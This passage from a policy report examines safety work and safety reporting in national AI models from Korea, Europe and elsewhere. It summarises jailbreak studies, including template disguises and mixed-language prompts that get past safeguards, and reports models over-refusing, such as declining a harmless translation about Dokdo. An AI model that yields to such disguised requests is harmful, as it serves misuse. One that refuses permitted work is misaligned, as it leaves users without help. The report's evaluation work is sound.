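2. The second returned to the 38 risk categories. It used direct preference optimisation, a method that compares pairs of answers and trains the model towards the better one. Upstage rewarded suitable refusals and safe completions, and added separate material on sensitive Korean history and social issues.

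Upstage was concerned that the model would lose the reasoning ability it had just gained, so the company mixed some of the reasoning exercises into the second phase. This was a sensible precaution against the competition between tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

Upstage gave no evidence of how well this worked. It published results on 30 benchmarks, 13 in Korean and 17 in English, but none measures safety. It reported exact numbers of training samples for tool use, 161,608 of one type and 177,375 of another, but no number for safety examples. It described how the model should respond to a question about bombs, but not how often the model does so or how often it refuses to answer a historian.

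### A.X K1: 7.5 million examples and no safety category

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model with 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion for each token. The company had about four months to develop it. Pretraining took about 73 days, which left less than seven weeks for any work that could not be done in parallel.

The developers removed personal information from the pretraining text. The rest of the pipeline selected documents by quality, subject and difficulty, and gave extra weight to science and mathematics.

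SK Telecom then trained the model on 2.91 million direct example answers and 4.60 million with reasoning written out. It sorted both sets, in each of two languages, into mathematics, code, science and knowledge, instruction following, tool use, and "general", with no category for safety.

The examples may still have contained refusals. A set the size of the 16,000 refusals used for Apertus 1.5 would have made up only 0.2% of SK Telecom's 7.5 million examples, and could easily have fitted into the "general" category, which held nearly a million. Many of the answers came from other developers' open models, which refuse some requests, so A.X K1 may also have learned refusals that SK Telecom didn't plan.

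The next step leaves less room for doubt. SK Telecom drew the prompts for reinforcement learning "exclusively from the instruction-following domain". It scored each answer with

R = R(correct) + R(format)

where R(correct) is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and R(format) is 0 if the answer marks its reasoning properly and −1 if it doesn't. A correct, well-formatted answer earns 1, and a wrong, badly formatted one earns −2. Nothing in the sum depends on whether an answer could hurt someone. If an instruction was harmless, as most in such collections are, refusing it would presumably have counted as an error, so this stage may even have made the model slightly more willing to comply.

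SK Telecom tested the finished model in its reasoning mode on 23 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, knowledge, Korean, instruction following, long documents and tool use. The company named three limitations: the network between its processors, a smaller computing budget than its rivals had, and the lack of image or audio input. Neither the benchmarks nor the limitations cover safety, although the introduction lists faster adoption of "trustworthy AI" among the project's aims.

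A lack of computing power can't explain the gap. SK Telecom's 1,536 processors could have run the charter stage of the smaller Apertus model in ten minutes, or a stage a hundred times as large in less than 17 hours. The company could also find more resources for work it considered essential. When pretraining ran slower than planned, it expanded its cluster from 1,024 processors to 1,536 to stay on schedule.

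Lack of time is a better explanation, because people have to choose the prompts and read the answers. But Upstage faced the same deadline and still worked out policies for 38 kinds of risk. SK Telecom relied less on the state for processors than the other two teams did, so its thin report does not fit well with the idea that public money crowds out safety. With only three teams, differences in company culture could account for all of this.

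Leaving safety out of the report didn't visibly hurt SK Telecom, which passed the first round in January and had the highest total in the second. The ministry ran its own safety tests, and A.X K1 may have done well on them, but this can't fully explain the omission, because the ministry also tested mathematics and SK Telecom still published plenty of mathematics results.

### K-EXAONE: a score of 96.1

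Unlike Upstage, LG put a safety score on the first page of its *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026). The main chart shows seven capability results and one result for KGC-Safety, a test that LG made itself.

K-EXAONE, a 236-billion-parameter model, was trained first on example answers, then with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, and finally on preference data. Safety was one of five subjects in the preference training, alongside chat, instruction following, tool use and creative writing.

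In that stage the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Fixed rules and a judge model score each answer, and LG rescales the scores so that the worst answer gets −1 and the best gets 1:

A = 2 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) − 1

Four answers with scores of 2, 4, 8 and 10 would get values of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers with positive values and less likely to produce those with negative ones. The size of the change in likelihood depends on A.

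The method rewards an answer for being better than the others, even if all of them are bad. Suppose a user asks for poison, and all four answers help and score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The answer scoring 3, which helps a poisoner least, still gets the full value of 1. Over many rounds this can lead the model towards refusing, but it works faster if at least one of the answers is already a refusal. That depends partly on the earlier training on examples, and LG's description of that stage concentrates on Korean-language material and tool use.

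LG also reviewed its data and training for legal problems with things like copyright and personal information. The review protects people whose work or personal details are in the data, but it doesn't check for dangerous knowledge.

LG used WildJailbreak, a public set of adversarial prompts, and KGC-Safety for the tests. *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*, a page on the benchmark results site Wizwand, breaks the KGC-Safety scores down into four areas. The totals match those in LG's chart.

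| Model | Universal human values | Social safety | Korean sensitivity | Future risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 97.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 94.6 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | 76.0 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 66.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 63.6 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 46.7 | 58.0 |

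K-EXAONE's lead over OpenAI's open model comes mostly from Korean sensitivity, where it is 8 points ahead, while the two are level on social safety. A team that cares about national prestige would likely do best on Korean sensitivity. It is also the area foreign developers are most likely to neglect, so a Korean developer adds more by working on it than by repeating what OpenAI has done.

The large gap between K-EXAONE and the Chinese models is harder to interpret because LG both trained K-EXAONE and wrote the test, the kind of self-assessment that worried Sekine in Japan. LG's score has some outside support, since the company did relatively well on safety in the ministry's second round, though with a later model.

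The headline figure of 96.1 also applies only when the model reasons before it answers. Wizwand's *Safety on KGC-SAFETY in-house* lists K-EXAONE at 88.4 with reasoning switched off, about three times as far from a perfect 100. Operators often turn reasoning off to save money and time, so many users may get the less safe version.

### From one version to the next

LG's reported safety scores rose along with its models' capability. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 58.0 on KGC-Safety, and K-EXAONE scored 96.1. LG AI Research's model card, *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, reports a score of 99.8 for K-EXAONE 2.0, a 750-billion-parameter model from 2026.

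K-EXAONE 2.0 scores 99.8 on KGC-Safety, so that test is of little further use for tracking progress. LG added another test, ROK-Fortress, which LG AI Research describes as covering geopolitically sensitive situations. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 89.5 on it. The first K-EXAONE apparently scored only 60.9, a serious weakness that its January score of 96.1 on KGC-Safety did not reveal.

The two tests also rank models differently. One rival model on the card scored 82.8 on KGC-Safety and 47.6 on ROK-Fortress, while another scored 69.3 and 73.2. If a funder asked for "a safety benchmark" without naming one, each developer could pick the one that suits its model.

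At Upstage, capability grew quickly and the account of safety shrank. The company built Solar Open 2 to work as an agent, meaning that it can carry out long tasks by itself with software tools. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares it with its predecessor:

| Test | Solar Open 1 | Solar Open 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 15.4 | 70.4 |
| Difficult tasks on a computer's command line (Terminal Bench Hard) | 2.3 | 28.3 |
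| Using connected software services (MCP-Atlas) | 34.4 | 58.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 66.2 | 86.3 |
| Korean office work (Ko-GDPval) | 3.4 | 86.8 |

Upstage published no tests for the harms that an agent can do and a chatbot can't, such as deleting a customer's files, obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, or carrying out a fraud from start to finish for a dishonest user. None of its 16 English and 9 Korean benchmarks tests safety, and the description no longer includes the 38 risk categories.

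Safety training did take place. Upstage made twelve specialist models, one of them for safety and another for abstention, which presumably means holding back when the model doesn't know the answer. It trained each with example answers and reinforcement learning, then combined them into one model in four steps:

1. The system assigns each prompt to one of the twelve specialists, which acts as the teacher.
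2. The model being trained, the student, writes its own answer.
3. At every position in that answer, the system compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to each of the 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Training reduces the difference.

The student learns from its own answers, so the teacher can correct the mistakes it actually makes. This should help with safety, since a model that has started to give a harmful answer needs to learn how to stop. But each prompt has only one teacher, so if a request to write malicious code goes to the coding specialist, the safety specialist has no influence on the answer. It is unclear how Upstage handled such overlaps, how many safety prompts it used, or how well the safety specialist itself performed.

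Some of the agent training overlaps with safety. Upstage simulated customer service with a working database and a written policy. In some scenarios the simulated customer withheld identifying details, so the agent had to handle a failed identity check. Upstage then used a judge model and fixed rules to check whether the agent had followed the policy. A model trained this way should be less likely to give a stranger access to someone's account.

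Other precautions kept the agent from cheating in training. For software repair tasks, Upstage deleted the project's history so that the agent couldn't look up the real repair. This makes the capability scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't limit what the agent will do for a dishonest user.

The closest thing to a published agent-safety result is a banking test in which an agent serves customers under the bank's rules. Solar Open 2 scored 19.6, compared with 7.4 for the first version and 22.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model of similar size. The score combines competence and rule-following, so it doesn't show how many failures would have hurt anyone.

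Upstage also compared the two models' answers in 835 turns of Korean conversation without revealing which model had written them. Solar Open 2's answer won 44.1% of the time and DeepSeek's 26.6%. Solar Open 2's widest leads were in alignment, honesty and safety, which Upstage attributes to a better sense of what counts as harmful or contentious in Korea. The comparison is useful evidence about everyday conversation, but it is relative, so both answers could have been unsafe. It also provides little evidence about how safely a model would behave as an agent with access to a command line.

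Whether safety reporting grows with capability therefore depends on the developer. LG added a harder test as its models improved. Upstage described more safety work for a model that could barely operate a computer than for one that can fix most of the software bugs in a standard test.

### What silence proves

A little arithmetic shows how far silence can count against a team. Suppose half of all teams do substantial safety work and 90% of those mention it. Suppose 30% of the other teams also mention something. A report with nothing about safety then has a 12.5% chance of coming from a team that did substantial work:

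0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

If only 60% of the diligent teams mention their work, the chance rises to 36%. These figures are invented, but they show that what we can infer from a team's silence depends on how often diligent teams don't mention their work.

Developers are unlikely to leave out a good safety benchmark score, because running a public set of harmful prompts takes only a few hours and the score fits on one line of a table. LG put its safety score in the main chart. A company that publishes 23 or 30 other results but no safety score probably either didn't run such a test or didn't like the outcome.

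Teams have better reasons not to report dangerous-capability tests than other safety work. A detailed account of what a model knows about nerve agents could help people who want to misuse it, and a government laboratory may not let a company publish its findings. Outside testers also often work under confidentiality agreements. A blank in those rows of the table is therefore weaker evidence that no tests were run than a blank elsewhere.

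Upstage explained one gap in its Solar Open 2 report by stating that the composition of the data for the first two stages of post-training was outside the report's scope. Upstage may have reused every safety example from the first model, so the lack of a number for refusals is almost no evidence of how many the data contained, though the limited scope doesn't excuse the lack of a safety test.

Developers may also choose what to report based on what the funder scores. Upstage released the Solar Open 2 report in July 2026, shortly before the second-round results. The report included tests of office work, banking, command-line tasks and long documents, similar to those in the Artificial Analysis index, which was worth 25 points in that round. But developers worldwide publish results on these tests, so the ministry may not have influenced the choice.

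Information missing from one document is sometimes in another, so judging LG by a single document would miss part of its safety work. For details of its data reviews, LG refers readers to its ethics principles and its report on an older model, EXAONE 3.0. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0*, a collection of files for the newer model, includes a technical report as well as the card with the two safety scores.

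KT, a Korean telecoms company that was not one of the competition's teams, went further and wrote a separate report on safety. Its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) classifies risks for Korea and describes a way to test models for them and tools to reduce them. KT developed the method by studying Korea's AI Basic Act and international trends in AI governance, so legal duties seem to have been a large part of the motive.

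KT also included safety results in the report on its own model, *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). It grouped risks into harmful content, social and economic misuse, and violations of law or rights, then wrote prompts for realistic situations in each group. Its base model gave fewer unsafe answers than Llama-3.1-8B, an American model of similar size. KT acknowledged that the model was somewhat conservative about harmful content and said this was deliberate.

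Not reporting safety work causes a problem even if the work was good. A hospital or city government that installs an open model needs to know how the model answers questions about self-harm before deciding whether to add a filter. It can start from the developers' results for Apertus, but it would have to test A.X K1 itself, as would everyone else who installs that model.

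## Adversarial tests of national models

Anyone can download an open model and try to make it misbehave, so outsiders can check safeguards that its developer never described. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models from six countries this way. They concluded that developers of national models had often neglected basic safety. Their figures support this conclusion for one model and perhaps a second, but not for national models as a group.

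### Ten questions and 75 templates

Chae and colleagues started with ten harmful questions, two each on crime, exploitation and abuse, hate speech, self-harm, and sensitive history. They put each question into 75 templates from GPTFuzzer, a tool for generating jailbreaks. The templates disguise a request or surround it with misleading instructions. This gave 750 outputs for each model.

| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to the 10 plain questions | Attack success rate with templates |
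|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Meta (US) | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba (China) | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX (Thailand) | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG (South Korea) | 1 | 36.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral (France) | 2 | 73.6% |
| Llama3-70B | Meta (US) | 1 | 14.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral (France) | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba (China) | 0 | 61.5% |

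The plain questions are closer to what an ordinary user might type. The Nordic model gave harmful answers to half of them, so users could misuse it without a jailbreak. Alibaba's larger model passed all ten plain questions but failed 61.5% of the time when the same questions were disguised. A funder who tested only the plain questions would have missed those failures.

Ten questions are very few, though, and not all of them are clear-cut. The two on history ask for essays defending colonialism and slavery, which some developers would allow a model to write.

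### Who counts as national

Chae and colleagues define a sovereign model as one that a domestic developer builds with local data as an alternative to the dominant English-centred models. They treat public funding as typical but don't require it. Mistral's and Alibaba's models therefore count as sovereign, and only American models serve as the baseline. The jailbreak results exclude GPT-4o, the other American model in the study, so the safety baseline comes only from Meta.

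Meta's models did much better than everyone else's, but this doesn't show that private developers in general do better than national ones. If we count Typhoon, Exaone and the Nordic model as national, and Llama, Qwen and Ministral as their private peers of about the same size, the average attack success rate is 47.1% for the national models and 40.5% for the private ones. That gap of about 7 points is too small to show a difference between the groups, since scores within the private group alone differ by 58 points.

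Mistral is a private French company but has had some state backing. Moving its model to the national group changes the averages to 53.7% and 23.9% and widens the gap to about 30 points. The study's headline finding therefore depends heavily on how we classify Mistral.

It provides even less evidence about state funding. Of the six developers, only AI Sweden, a national research centre, resembles a publicly funded laboratory. SCBX, for example, is a Thai financial group. LG released Exaone 3 in August 2024, ten months before South Korea launched its competition, so the ministry's scorecard can't have caused any shortfall in LG's safety work at that time.

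### 750 outputs are not 750 trials

The attack success rates are less precise than they would be with 750 independent outputs, because the 750 outputs behind each rate come from only ten questions. A model that discusses a certain crime under one template will probably do so under many others, so the 75 answers to that question are partly repeats of one another.

A standard correction for this kind of clustering is

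effective number of outputs = 750 / (1 + 74ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the answers to the same question are. At 0, they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and at 1 they all succeed or fail together. The published totals don't reveal ρ, so the table tries three values. It gives rough 95% margins for how much worse the Thai and Nordic models did than Llama3-8B.

| ρ | Effective outputs | Typhoon: 18.4 points worse | Nordic: 55.2 points worse |
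|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | ±4.3 | ±4.2 |
| 0.1 | 89 | ±12.4 | ±12.1 |
| 0.3 | 32 | ±20.6 | ±20.1 |

The Nordic result holds up easily. The Thai result becomes doubtful at ρ = 0.3, although the true margins of error could be narrower because both models faced the same questions. The differences among Qwen2-7B, Typhoon and Exaone are too small to be meaningful at any of these values of ρ.

To solve the problem, the study needs more questions rather than more templates. It also used only one attack method, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that multi-turn conversations or other red-teaming methods might change the comparison. The GPTFuzzer templates are public, so a developer could have trained its model to resist them. If Meta did, Llama's lead would overstate how well it resists unfamiliar attacks. All nine models date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the same developers release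 now.

### How local training can weaken refusals

Chae and colleagues argue that training a model for local needs can make it easier to attack. Good independent evidence supports this claim.

A model refuses harmful requests because earlier training taught it to distinguish them from harmless ones. Research suggests that refusal depends on a fairly small part of the model's internal activity. Further training on, say, Thai text changes the model's weights to make Thai answers more likely. If the new data contains no harmful requests, nothing in it corrects the model when those changes disrupt its refusals. Most of the new examples also train the model to answer whatever the user asks.

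Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues extended this work to nine languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026). They generated 1,000 harmless English questions and answers, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Portuguese and Tagalog. They trained six small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on each version and gave them 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Native speakers reviewed the translated requests.

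Google's Gemma-3-1B changed the most. It complied with 30.2% of the harmful requests in English before the extra training, 65.5% after training on harmless English data, 72.0% after Portuguese data, and 76.8% after Hindi data. When the requests were in Portuguese, compliance rose from 17.7% to 60.3%. A gentler training setting made the increases smaller but didn't prevent them.

After training in other languages, the larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English. But the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as it had before the training. A team that tested only in English would have thought its model had become safer.

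Other models became more cautious. Alibaba's smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, complied with 83.2% of English requests before Hindi training and 36.5% after. It also answered fewer harmless requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its quality was simply collapsing. Scores on a general knowledge test did not predict whether a model would become more or less safe, so a team can't assume that an adaptation is safe just because the model has kept its other abilities.

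National teams usually train larger models, and for much longer, than Hawkins and colleagues did. Their experiments trained only a small set of added weights, and the larger models changed less, so the size of the effect on a 70-billion-parameter national model could be quite different. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also covers only fairly small models, and only in English.

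*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, cites an experiment in which even training on invented languages weakened safeguards. The data didn't have to describe a real culture to have this effect, which suggests that learning a new language can itself disrupt refusals. The review also cites a study in which prompts that mixed languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. Those models are old, but many people in Africa and Asia mix languages in everyday speech, so national models need to be tested with mixed-language prompts.

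### A security test of newer Korean models

The best recent evidence comes from South Korea. The American company Scale AI and Korea's AI Safety Institute built ROK-FORTRESS, a benchmark of 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of military or infrastructure information. LG later reported scores on it for its K-EXAONE models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on the benchmark, four of them Korean: LG's K-EXAONE, Upstage's Solar Open, Naver's HyperCLOVA X Seed and Kakao's Kanana 2. They did not test SK Telecom's A.X K1.

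Each task has its own list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about what the model's answer contains. Each question carries a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how dangerous that information would be. The risk score for a task is

100 × (weights of the harmful items in the answer) / (all the weights on the list)

Suppose a list has six items weighted 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, for a total of 12. An answer containing one item of weight 1 and one of weight 3 scores 33 out of 100, while a refusal scores 0. The weighted score is more informative than an attack success rate, in which a vague hint and a working recipe count the same.

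Average risk scores ranged from 6 to 51. Anthropic's two Claude models scored lowest. Solar Open was in a middle group with two OpenAI models. K-EXAONE, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 had notably higher scores, as did DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3.

These results hardly match what the Korean developers reported. K-EXAONE scored 96.1 out of 100 on LG's own safety test, yet outside testers found it among the riskier models. Upstage published no safety score for Solar Open, only a long description of how it trained the model to refuse, and Solar Open did best of the four. Upstage's description now looks like better evidence of safety work than LG's score.

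Lee and colleagues paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. Solar Open's caution also led it to refuse about 19% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. The other three Korean models refused few. The experts deliberately made these harmless prompts borderline, so the rate for everyday questions is probably much lower.

Lee and colleagues' appendix places Solar Open among the models with low risk and many needless refusals, and the other three Korean models among those with high risk and few refusals. This contradicts their conclusion that the Korean models consistently balance safety and usefulness well. The appendix deserves more weight because it gives the underlying comparison.

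Red-teamers refined the attacks on American models until they worked, which should have made American models look worse and Korean ones better. Three of the Korean models still had above-median risk, so their position may be somewhat worse than the ranking suggests. HyperCLOVA X was also one of the three judges, but Lee and colleagues compared several panels of judges with human markers and found that the choice of panel made little difference.

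LG has since reported a much better ROK-FORTRESS score for K-EXAONE 2.0. The improvement may well be real, but 791 of the 1,235 tasks are public, along with their marking lists, so a developer could train on them. The remaining 444 tasks would be a better check of LG's progress.

### Pictures, Korean history and a telecoms company's comparison

The second recent Korean benchmark tests models that can read images. In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), Kim, An and colleagues from Korea University and the telecoms company KT tested 12 such models. One part adapts an existing English set of general risks. The other starts from 533 sensitive Korean topics and combines pictures with both plain and disguised requests. The models include one each from SK Telecom, Naver and NC AI, three companies that entered the state's competition. A.X K1, K-EXAONE and Solar Open were not tested.

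| Model | Developer | General risks: attack success | General risks: refusals | Korean topics: attack success | Korean topics: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X-4.0-VL-Light | SK Telecom | 61.6% | 4.7% | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| VARCO-VISION-2.0 | NC AI | 42.9% | 17.3% | 28.6% | 26.8% |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK | Naver | 29.4% | 38.0% | 10.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 44.7% | 19.0% | 48.6% | 13.3% |
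| Ministral-3 14B | Mistral | 41.2% | 9.6% | 32.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | OpenAI | 13.3% | 60.6% | 14.5% | 41.9% |

Test results differ more among the Korean companies' models than between those models and foreign ones. SK Telecom's model was the most vulnerable of all 12 models on general risks, scoring 17 points worse than Gemma. Naver's was the safest on Korean topics. NC AI's and Mistral's 14-billion-parameter models had similar results.

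SK Telecom's poor result is consistent with how little it later reported about safety work on A.X K1. However, the test used a different model. A.X K1 is much larger and cannot read images.

Naver's results for general risks are nearly identical to those of a Microsoft model in almost every category, which suggests that one of the two rows contains an error. Its results for Korean topics don't have this problem, but refusals account for much of the model's success there. Kim and colleagues found that models that often refused requests on their benchmark also tended to refuse harmless requests elsewhere. In one of their examples, a user asked for a translation of remarks about Dokdo, the islets that Japan also claims, and for an explanation of the controversy. The model declined because a translation might cause an international dispute. A developer that worries mainly about national embarrassment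 could easily produce a model like this.

KT has a commercial interest in such comparisons. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* compares KT's models with Llama and a small version of LG's EXAONE. KT's smaller model is reasonably close in size to LG's, with 2.3 billion parameters against 2.4 billion. But KT used its own test and measured the share of answers that were not unsafe, so every refusal, necessary or not, raised a model's score. KT's result is a reason to test Mi:dm independently. In KSAFE-MM, Kim and colleagues used Mi:dm to write the disguised requests but did not include it among the 12 models they attacked.

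Outside Korea, researchers have made some of the tools for similar comparisons. Suzuki and colleagues tested 12 Japanese models with AnswerCarefully, and Kim and colleagues built a Japanese version of their benchmark. Hawkins and colleagues published their harmful requests in Hindi, which anyone could use to test Sarvam's or BharatGen's models. The Emirati model K2-Think was publicly jailbroken soon after its launch, but that incident provides no comparison with similar models. A separate multilingual test by Lee and colleagues included Arabic but no Emirati model.

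### Size, language and base model

Size explains little of the variation in these tests, so it doesn't excuse weak refusals in national models, which are often small. In Chae and colleagues' study, Meta's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models had almost the same attack success rate. Alibaba's larger model had nearly twice the rate of its smaller one, while Mistral's larger model had a lower rate than its smaller one. On ROK-FORTRESS, the high-risk group included both Kanana 2, with 30 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion.

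Language makes more difference, and sometimes in national models' favour. On ROK-FORTRESS, translating the attacks into Korean lowered the average risk score by about 10 points, which surprised Lee and colleagues. They suspected that translation had spoiled attacks that red-teamers had polished in English. To check, they removed the disguises and left only short, direct requests. The average difference between the languages then almost disappeared, but it varied by type of model:

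- The five foreign open models complied more often in Korean than in English, by 6 points on average.
- K-EXAONE and Solar Open complied about equally often in both.
- HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 complied less often in Korean, by 15 and 7 points.

When a Korean speaker asks a blunt question, a Korean model's safeguards therefore work at least as well as they do in English, while a foreign open model's tend to work less well in Korean than in English. Local safety work provides this advantage, but it doesn't stop a determined attacker, who can write to HyperCLOVA X in English.

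Small models can have larger safety gaps in languages with little training data. Lee and colleagues reran an older test in ten languages and compared the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with the rate in four widely used languages. The rate in the first three was 17.4 percentage points higher for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, 9.4 points higher for LG's EXAONE 3.5-7.8B, and 0.7 points higher for Google's Gemma-2-9B. EXAONE, the Korean national model, falls between two private American models of about its size, so being a national model does not explain its gap.

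Chae and colleagues' study allows the closest control for the base model. AI Sweden's Nordic model and SCBX's Typhoon are both built on Llama 3, so we can compare each with Meta's version of the same size. Chae and colleagues describe the attack success rates as two to three times higher than Meta's, but their figures give factors of 2.2 for Typhoon and 4.5 for the Nordic model. The Nordic comparison is cleaner because the researchers ran that model and Llama3-8B with the same sampling settings. Its 55-point gap is too large for size or the clustering of questions to explain. The questions appear to have been in English, so the gap probably doesn't come from testing the Nordic model in a language Meta had neglected either.

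The cause is less certain because Chae and colleagues don't specify which version of Llama 3 AI Sweden started from. Meta publishes a pretrained version and a finished one, and Chae and colleagues compared the Nordic model with the finished one. If AI Sweden also started from that version, further training probably weakened the model's refusals. The pretrained version rarely refuses requests, so if AI Sweden started there, it did too little to train the model to refuse. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either the Nordic model or Typhoon, which makes the second explanation plausible.

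The Nordic model's other results also suggest that its post-training was weak in general. It scored 61.4% on questions about Norwegian society, slightly below Llama's 62.4%. Two Norwegian speakers gave its answers 1.8 out of 5 for fitting local norms, and gave Llama's 2.9. Typhoon's extra training did improve its fluency, which two Thai speakers rated at 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for Llama.

The Nordic model's weakness is therefore the only large difference that remains after all three controls, and the model's developer is publicly backed. But a private team with equally little post-training experience might have made the same mistake, and Mistral, which has far more experience, released a model that did slightly worse.

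## What happened when national models were opened to the public

Members of the public type whatever occurs to them, unlike researchers who attack a model with questions chosen in advance. A public launch also tests the developer's judgement about when a model is ready and what to tell people before they use it. The best-documented case is Lucie, the French model whose developers closed its chat site after two days.

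### Lucie's two days online

The French supercomputing agency GENCI granted the Lucie model processor time on the Jean Zay machine as one of its "Grand Challenge" projects (GENCI, *Lucie-7B*, 2025). The software company Linagora and its partners trained Lucie there from September to December 2024. Lorré's *Lucie 7B* (2025) puts the training at about 500,000 GPU-hours, which would be worth about $1 million at $2 an hour.

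A larger sum came through France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan. Linagora and eight partners won one of its calls for projects, and the state investment bank Bpifrance provides the money. Lorré, a research director at Linagora, gives the project's budget as €10.5 million over two years from 1 September 2024, with education as the main use. The project only kicked off on 21 January 2025. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) says the developers meant to use this second grant to build "aligned versions" of Lucie, meaning versions with further training in how to behave.

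Linagora opened a chat site to everyone on 23 January, two days after the kick-off, so the chatbot predated that work. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B-Instruct* lists the roughly 325,000 example conversations used to train it. ChatGPT and Google's Gemma wrote nearly all the answers, and about three-quarters of the examples were in English. The developers removed answers in which the assistant introduced itself as another model, and added 480 examples to teach Lucie its identity. They list no examples chosen to teach it to refuse, though some of ChatGPT's answers may have been refusals. The card has no section on the model's limitations.

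Users soon found mistakes in the French chatbot Lucie. Guy (2025), in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*, reports that it said cow's eggs were a healthy and nutritious food and that the square root of a goat was one. It also multiplied 5 by (3+2) and got 17, which is the answer if you ignore the brackets. Sugy (2025), in *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul*, adds that it estimated the weight of the holes in a Gruyère at 10 to 20 grams, and that it would talk like Adolf Hitler if a user asked politely.

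Linagora had planned a month-long trial, according to Le Bonbon's *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025). It closed the site on Saturday 25 January and published an explanation that evening. The company called the launch premature and Lucie an academic research project. It said it had known that the model's reasoning was unsatisfactory and its instruction training only partial, but had wrongly thought it could put the site online anyway. It also said that it should have told users about these limits and had been "carried away by our own enthusiasm". Linagora's general director, Michel-Marie Maudet, told CNN that the team would update the model and test it privately before another public launch.

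Lucie's weights stayed available for download, and by 21 March OpenLLM-France, the community behind the model, had published a revised chat version. That month Gouvert and colleagues wrote that they had never intended Lucie as an assistant like ChatGPT. They said they had left out preference training because gathering the data was "beyond our resources in terms of time and human labor".

This is what one would expect of a team with plenty of processors and few paid staff. The charter stage of the smaller Apertus model, which is about the size of Lucie, took only 0.05% as much computing as Lucie's pretraining, an amount Linagora could easily have found. But Linagora lacked people to write and compare answers, and the grant that could pay for them had barely started.

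### What more safety money would have prevented

Most of the mistakes that made Lucie famous came from weak capability. Refusal training does not teach a model arithmetic, and safety testers would have told Linagora little new about Lucie's reasoning. Better post-training would probably have helped somewhat. In March, Lorré reported that the chat model did better at mathematics than Meta's Llama 2 but worse than Llama 3.1. Capability and safety are hard to separate entirely here, since the most likely harm from a model for schools is that pupils believe its wrong answers, but the remedy is a better model or a later launch.

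The Hitler impression is different because a chatbot that does one for any pupil who asks lacks a basic safeguard, even if a history teacher might have a use for it. Modest spending could probably have fixed this. In Japan, a few hundred handwritten examples were enough to stop LLM-jp's model answering a blunt request for murder methods. None of the reported conversations with Lucie involved weapons or fraud, so its launch provides hardly any evidence about deliberate misuse.

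The third problem was that Linagora presented a research model as something close to a product. On 3 January it published a statement about Lucie's logo, a woman in a blue, white and red shawl meant to recall both Marianne, the symbol of France, and Scarlett Johansson. When the site opened, an education ministry account for literature teachers announced that Lucie should be adapted for schools during 2025. People reasonably concluded that Lucie would become a classroom tool. Sugy reports that the ministry was not yet part of the project, although the grant required Linagora to work on educational uses.

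Correcting this would have cost almost nothing. After closing the site, Linagora let people register to test Lucie later, and it could have started that way. Linagora's own researchers drew a similar lesson in *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français* (Hunter, 2025), which advises anyone building a fully open French model to warn the public that they are not making a French ChatGPT.

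More safety money would therefore have directly addressed one of the three problems, the one that drew the least ridicule. It might also have helped indirectly. Linagora said it had opened the site partly to collect conversations to use as training data, so it was hoping the public would supply some of the labour it couldn't afford. If the state had paid for annotators earlier, Linagora would have had one less reason to open an unfinished model to the public.

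### Why 23 January

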